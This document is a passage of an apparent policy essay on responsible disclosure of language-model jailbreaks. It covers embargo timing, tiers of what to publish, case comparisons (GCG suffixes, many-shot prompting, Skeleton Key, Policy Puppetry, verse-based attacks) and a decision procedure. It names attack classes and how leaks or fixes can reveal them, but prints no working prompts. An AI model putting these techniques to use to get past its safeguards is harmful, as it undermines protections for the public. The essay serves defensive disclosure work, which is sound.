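A silent vendor should not be able to delay everyone else forever. The finder can try a second address, a personal contact and then a coordinator, and record the date of each attempt. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* allows an embargo to end once enough vendors are ready, even if some are not. It gives no formula for "enough" but suggests considering the vendors' market share and the danger to public safety or infrastructure.

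Market share is a poor guide to when to end the embargo on a jailbreak, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable model. If nine of ten vendors have made a fix but the tenth has the most capable model, ending the embargo would give attackers a way to jailbreak the model they most want. Waiting for the tenth vendor protects almost nobody, however, if its model gives little help beyond what is freely available.

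CERT/CC also says that an embargo must end immediately when information about the flaw becomes public, and should end early if there is evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw or have working attack code. With ordinary software, one reason to publish at that point is that users can install a patch or switch off the affected product. Users of a chatbot can do nothing about a jailbreak that helps somebody else build a weapon, so the most urgent step after a leak is to tell every vendor still waiting in a later group. The finder doesn't need to post the prompt herself just because the embargo has ended.

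### When one vendor fixes its model first

FIRST warns vendors that publishing a fix can reveal that other vendors' products have the same flaw. The changes to Linux before the Meltdown announcement gave a similar clue. A vendor of a closed model can usually avoid this, because it can change its classifier without publishing anything. Someone who doesn't already have the jailbreak will notice only that the model refuses certain requests. These vendors can therefore deploy each fix as soon as it is ready, without waiting for one another as software companies often must, and delay only the announcement until the agreed date.

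A vendor can reveal a jailbreak method even if it fixes the problem without an announcement. If a new classifier blocks many harmless requests that share an unusual format, users will complain in public, and an attacker may guess that the format works on other models. Attackers who already have the jailbreak will notice that it has stopped working and may hurry to use it on other models. An error message that names the blocked technique would make both problems worse. Like the general precaution used in the DNS patches, a classifier that covers a broad family of attacks reveals less than one that blocks a single format, but it may also refuse more harmless requests.

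The risk is greater with open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard. Once a developer releases a new version, anyone can compare it with the old one and search for prompts that only the new version blocks. The developer should use the new version privately at first and release it on the shared publication date. If a vendor has to act earlier because attackers are already using the jailbreak on its model, it should warn the coordinator before making any visible change, so the other vendors can bring their fixes forward.

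## Choosing what to publish and when

After the finder has warned the affected vendors and agreed on a publication date with them, she still has to decide what to publish. This table lists six levels of release, and each adds something to the one above it.

| What she releases | What defenders gain over the row above | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Vendors she missed can ask for details | A reason to search |
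| Which models it affects | Those vendors can investigate, and their customers can add filters or change models | A choice of targets |
| The class of technique | Any vendor can write its own examples and test with them | A starting point for their own version |
| A redacted method with results | Researchers can judge the evidence and see which safeguards held | Fewer dead ends |
| Full prompts | Anyone can reproduce the attack and train a classifier on it | A working attack that needs no skill |
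| Automated attack code | Anyone can generate new attacks and test each new model | Fresh prompts after vendors block the old ones |

The most dangerous detail to publish depends on the attack. Even a general description of the verse attack gives away nearly all of it, because anyone who learns that harmful requests work better as poems can write a poem or ask a model for one. Knowing that optimized suffixes work helps an attacker little unless she can also build the search that finds them. Publishing the search code is more dangerous than publishing a single suffix, because the code can produce another suffix once vendors block the first.

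The finder can test how much her draft reveals by asking a trusted colleague who has not seen the jailbreak to rebuild it from the draft in a day. If he succeeds, withholding the prompt protects very little. F5's research agents ran an unplanned version of this test when they extracted the verse attack's pattern from a paper that contained none of the working poems.

Publishing results without the method can still help defenders. When Microsoft tested a jailbreak called Skeleton Key in 2024, GPT-4 mostly resisted it, and Microsoft concluded that keeping a developer's instructions separate from the user's was a useful defence. But results also show attackers which models are easiest to attack, which worried Barton-Cooper when he published his own results. One compromise is to give exact success rates for models that resisted or that vendors have since fixed, and to list the others only as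 affected.

Attack code includes some tools built for other purposes. Barton-Cooper, whose jailbreak grew out of a safety research tool, advises researchers who plan to release such a tool to first ask how many changes would turn it into a working attack.

A finder can also release different levels of detail to different people. CyberSecTools' *0DIN Multi-Model Guardrail Jailbreak "Correct Me"*, an entry in a product directory, describes a jailbreak for which 0DIN published a summary and scores for four models. Subscribers to 0DIN's threat feed could also get the complete prompts and signatures for detecting them. This gives defenders training material without making it public, but its safety depends on how well 0DIN checks who subscribes.

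### Six decisions compared

Most researchers who found well-known jailbreaks told vendors before publishing. Zou and colleagues told the companies whose closed models they had attacked with suffixes. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic shared the details of many-shot prompting in confidence with academics and competing developers. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that the jailbreak worked on seven models from six developers, all of whom Microsoft had told before publication. Microsoft also shared its findings on Crescendo, another jailbreak, so that other vendors could check whether they were affected. Euronews (2025) reports that the researchers behind the verse study alerted every company involved and offered each the full dataset.

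HiddenLayer, which sells AI security tools, appears to be the exception. In April 2025 it published a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry. Its research post printed the full template and didn't mention notifying vendors, though HiddenLayer may have warned some privately. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* lists eight developers whose models the jailbreak defeated, in some cases after minor adjustments.

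| Finder | Notice to vendors | What became public | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, length not stated | Paper, code and example suffixes | Plain GCG did much worse on later versions of GPT-4; no general fix |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Yes, length not stated | Method and results | Partial fix at Anthropic; later studies of both attacks and defences |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Yes, length not stated | Method, an example and a version in a public testing tool | Microsoft updated its own products |
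| HiddenLayer, 2025 | None mentioned | Full template | No confirmed fix |
| Bisconti and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, length not stated | Method, results and a harmless sample poem | Only Anthropic had replied by early December |
| Barton-Cooper, 2026 | At least ten months for the first vendors told | Outline and results, with a private report on request | Several newer models resist; cause unknown |

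Barton-Cooper is the only one of these finders whose notice period outsiders can estimate. He began reporting in September 2025, and his public account discusses FAR.AI's results from July 2026. For the others, "before publication" could mean a day or several months, so outsiders cannot judge whether vendors had enough time. Finders could make that judgement possible, at no loss to themselves, by publishing the date of each notice.

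The amount of notice vendors get also doesn't seem to depend on how dangerous a jailbreak is. 0DIN (2026) published a low-severity jailbreak of three Claude models 357 days after its disclosure date. HiddenLayer published its template, which worked on models from many vendors, without stating any notice period. A day after Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) covered that template, CERT/CC released a note on two other jailbreaks that worked on many of the same companies' services. CERT/CC had given the vendors it notified at least 17 days' notice, and the note described only the class of technique. The public could still learn from it that the problem existed across the industry, which was also HiddenLayer's main point.

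Anthropic and Microsoft had a further advantage because each was both finder and vendor, and had protections in place on its own systems when it published. Neither reports whether other vendors were ready. A company that sets its own publication date may be tempted to pick one that suits its own repairs, and it can avoid suspicion of this by letting an intermediary set the date.

### The reasons they gave

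The most common reason for publishing was that attackers would soon have the method anyway. Zou and colleagues wrote that their technique was straightforward, resembled earlier work and could be developed by any dedicated team. They thought the added harm would be small "for the time being" because people already shared handwritten jailbreaks widely. Anil and colleagues expected someone else to discover many-shot prompting soon, because it was simple and long context windows were attracting attention. Barton-Cooper found that other researchers had already published every component of his prompt.

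Barton-Cooper's case offers some evidence for this argument. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known anonymous jailbreaker, independently built a similar prompt and posted it shortly after Barton-Cooper had made his. Keeping one template secret therefore protected less than it appeared to. But an attacker who has read about six techniques still doesn't know which combination of them works on this year's flagship models, and she could learn that from a full release.

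Anthropic gave two reasons for publishing that concern defenders. It wanted other researchers to help find a fix and hoped to encourage vendors to share such discoveries openly. The first aim was at least partly met, since later papers tested new defences against many-shot prompting, but another paper, *PANDAS*, strengthened the attack.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that the models of 2024 did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived. That was a sensible argument for publishing in 2024, but it implies more caution as models become more dangerous. By June 2026 Anthropic was keeping Claude Mythos 5 from the public because of its hacking ability. A finder who cites the 2023 or 2024 releases as precedents should check whether the low estimate of harm behind them still applies to the models she has broken.

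HiddenLayer argued that its template showed that models cannot reliably monitor their own output and need outside security tools. Jason Martin, its director of adversarial research, told Forbes that the weakness was rooted in the models' training data and harder to fix than a flaw in code. HiddenLayer sells such security tools, as Forbes mentions, but that doesn't make its argument wrong, and FAR.AI's results also favour several layers of defence. However, HiddenLayer could have supported the argument with a list of affected models and success rates, without printing the template. Printing it mainly helped people who wanted to run it, including small vendors testing their own products.

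Bisconti and colleagues withheld their working poems for safety and printed a poem about baking a cake, which has the same structure but asks for nothing harmful. But they described how they automated the conversion into verse, using five of their poems as examples of style. A reader without the poems can't repeat that exactly, but can easily try something close to it. Withholding the poems therefore kept ready-made weapons requests out of circulation but didn't keep the technique from attackers. In May 2026 The Indian Express printed an elaborate line from one of the prompts, in an article that reached a much larger audience than the paper. A finder who speaks to journalists should give them only the harmless sample.

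### What happened after publication

None of these finders reports a crime that resulted from a release. That is weak evidence that the releases were safe, because people who misuse a published prompt seldom say where they got it, and the finder can't see their conversations.

Fixes are almost as hard to trace. Zou and colleagues did not know how anyone could fix the vulnerability their suffixes exploited. Nearly three years later, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack, though he thought its work on classifiers was relevant. Microsoft gives the clearest account of a repair. It updated its Copilot assistants and used a filter to block Skeleton Key on the models it manages for customers, including models from other developers. It also added the attack to PyRIT, its public testing tool, so customers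 could check their own products. Anyone else could use PyRIT too, and Microsoft did not report how many other affected vendors had finished their repairs by then.

### Pliny's unreleased jailbreak

Pliny usually posts his methods openly. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), citing Time magazine, reports that he began doing so after several companies ignored his private warnings. He runs an online community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together, and he has worked with OpenAI on its safeguards.

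In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a jailbreak for all the flagship models and to be withholding it for a disclosure period. If the claim was true, he had a method that defeats both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's search that month found no such method, but it left out adaptive attacks, so the claim could be true. However, the claim is known only from an aggregator's copy of his post. No one has independently confirmed it, and there is no public record of a later release or fix.

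Pliny's previous claim is a reason for caution. In June he announced that he had got past Fable 5's safeguards less than 48 hours after the model's release. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Without an independent test, outsiders can't tell who was right about June, let alone July.

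Pliny also expressed fear of "model bans". The fear was plausible, because the US restrictions on Fable 5 had ended only on 30 June. A public claim about every flagship model could lead officials to act before anyone has checked it, which is another reason to have it checked before publishing.

Announcing a jailbreak without publishing the prompt reveals only that the jailbreak exists, which helps vendors only if they also receive the prompt. According to The Indian Express, some finders hoard jailbreaks so that they can use them before companies close the loophole. Outsiders can't tell a hoarded jailbreak from one that is being withheld until it is fixed. A responsible finder can show the difference by naming the vendors she has told and the date the embargo ends.

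She can also make her claim easier to check. If she publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the prompt, she can later prove that she had that exact text when she published the hash. She should add random characters to the text before hashing it, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess. The hash doesn't prove that the jailbreak works, so she should also ask a body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute to run it and confirm how many models it works on.

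### From these decisions to a procedure

The finder should first estimate the capability gain. If there is none, she can publish at any level after telling the vendors, however many models the jailbreak works on. The four cases below assume that attackers would gain something.

She should then list the people she still needs to reach after her private reports. The vendors she told already have the prompt, so publication is mainly for the vendors and hosts she missed, customers, and researchers who might design a better defence. She should choose the lowest level of release that lets those people act. Hosts may need only the class of technique. Researchers usually also need results, and she can send the full prompt privately to those whose identity and purpose she has checked.

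Before contacting anyone, a researcher should write down a publication date and the events that would change it. Otherwise she will have to decide under pressure, perhaps while a vendor asks for more time and a journalist asks for the prompt.

### A jailbreak that works on one model only

If a jailbreak has worked on only one model, the finder should at first tell only that model's vendor. Her failed attempts on other models don't rule out transfer, so she can then offer a private copy to the vendors of equally capable models.

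After the vendor fixes the vulnerability, the researcher can publish the redacted method and results. Publishing the full prompts is reasonable once the vendor has blocked variants of the attack and serious attempts to adapt it to other models have failed. By then, attackers would gain little from the prompts, and other researchers could use them to study why one model was vulnerable.

If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the researcher should send the evidence to the vendor at once and ask for an immediate block, even one that also stops some harmless requests. Publishing wouldn't speed up the block unless the vendor was ignoring her.

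If the vendor stays silent past the deadline, the researcher should publish that the model is affected and what kind of harm is possible, but withhold the method. Customers can then add their own filters, and the publicity gives the vendor a reason to respond. If that doesn't work and customers need to know the class of technique to protect themselves, she can publish that too.

A vendor may reply to the person who found a jailbreak but decide not to act. The security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a way to make Claude attack computer networks, and the loophole was still open weeks later. The Indian Express explains that closing it could also stop companies from testing their own defences. The finder should ask such a vendor for its reasons, because the vendor may be right that the legitimate uses matter more. If the decision is final, a longer embargo serves no purpose, and the finder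 can publish enough for customers to watch for misuse.

### A jailbreak that works only on weak or open-weight models

A researcher who finds a jailbreak should tell the developers of the affected models and the large companies that host them. She should also ask the vendors of flagship models to test the prompt, since an adapted version may work on their models.

A jailbreak prompt matters less for downloaded models than one might expect from the number of permanently vulnerable copies. Anyone with a copy can change the model, and newer tools remove its safety training with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told The Indian Express that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. An attacker with a private copy may therefore not need a jailbreak. The prompt is more useful against a hosted product, where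 she can't alter the model, or if she lacks the hardware to run a copy.

It is usually sensible to publish the names of the affected models, the class of technique and redacted results after about a month, by which time the large hosts can have a classifier running. Small hosts learn of the problem only from publication, so long secrecy would leave them exposed. Publishing full prompts is acceptable if the affected models give no dangerous help beyond what an attacker could get from a copy with its safeguards removed or from another tool.

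The finder should hold back the prompts if a flagship vendor reports that they also work on its model, or if the affected open-weight model is among the most capable and removing its safeguards takes more skill than pasting a prompt. A developer's silence matters less here than in the other cases, since hosts can install filters without its help. If people are already misusing the jailbreak on hosted services, she should warn every host she can reach and publish the class of technique early. She can't stop misuse on private copies, but she can tell a government body what kind of help people are seeking.

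### A jailbreak that works on every model and that vendors can fix

In this case the finder gains most by reporting the jailbreak privately and saying nothing in public for now. She should tell a government testing body and all the affected vendors within a week or two, using an intermediary for any vendors she can't reach herself. A reasonable embargo to propose is six weeks, the minimum notice that the Boundary Point researchers gave.

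During the embargo, the researcher should ask each vendor how its fix performs on new variants of the jailbreak, not just on her wording. When the vendors that matter most have a working defence, she can publish the list of models, the class of technique and the redacted results. She should withhold the full prompts for several more months, then release only some of them and keep the rest for private tests. Code that generates new variants should stay with vendors and testing bodies for longer, since it could defeat a defence that works against a fixed set of prompts.

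One vendor's request for more time shouldn't move the date unless its model would give attackers substantially more than they could get elsewhere. In that case, one extension with a new fixed date is reasonable. If a vendor never answers, the finder should still publish on the agreed date but describe only the class of technique, or say only that the flaw exists if knowing the class is enough to rebuild the attack. Listing the vendor as "notified, no reply" puts pressure on it without telling attackers how often the jailbreak works on its model.

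If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the finder should treat this like a leak and immediately send the prompt to every vendor that hasn't received it. Vendors should deploy whatever partial block they have. The finder should then publish the class of technique if small vendors could use it to protect themselves, but not the full prompt, since many attackers may still lack it.

### A jailbreak that works on every model with no fix in sight

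In 2023, Zou and colleagues published their jailbreak method in full, including the code. They believed that attackers had little to gain from the models available then, and that academic researchers would find the problem harder to study without the method. Full publication would be much harder to defend for a jailbreak that unlocks the most dangerous abilities of a current flagship model, because attackers would benefit at once, while defenders might not benefit for years.

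The finder should tell every affected vendor and a government testing body, and offer the method in confidence to researchers who work on defences. Even without a fix, vendors can watch accounts more closely, limit who may use the riskiest abilities, or delay the release of a more capable model that would share the weakness. The finder should ask vendors to take these measures by a fixed date, instead of asking for a repair they can't deliver.

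The researcher should publicly disclose only that the flaw exists and which kinds of model it affects, adding the class of technique only if a colleague can't rebuild the attack from it. She should keep the prompts and code private for as long as attackers would gain much from them. Withholding these details means that the public has to take her word for a serious claim and that small vendors won't know what to look for. Confirmation by an independent tester would give the public more reason to believe her but would do little to help small vendors.

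However, secrecy shouldn't continue by default, because somebody else may find the jailbreak, as Pliny did with a prompt much like Barton-Cooper's, or a new defence may emerge. The finder should agree with the vendors to review the decision every six months, and search each time for signs that the method has spread. If attackers are already sharing it, publishing the class of technique and the results does little further harm and lets many more defenders look for a defence. If the vendors ignore her, she should take the evidence to governments, which can restrict access to a model, before she considers releasing more to the public. Threatening to publish everything by a deadline would be of little use here, since even a vendor that took the threat seriously would have no fix to offer.
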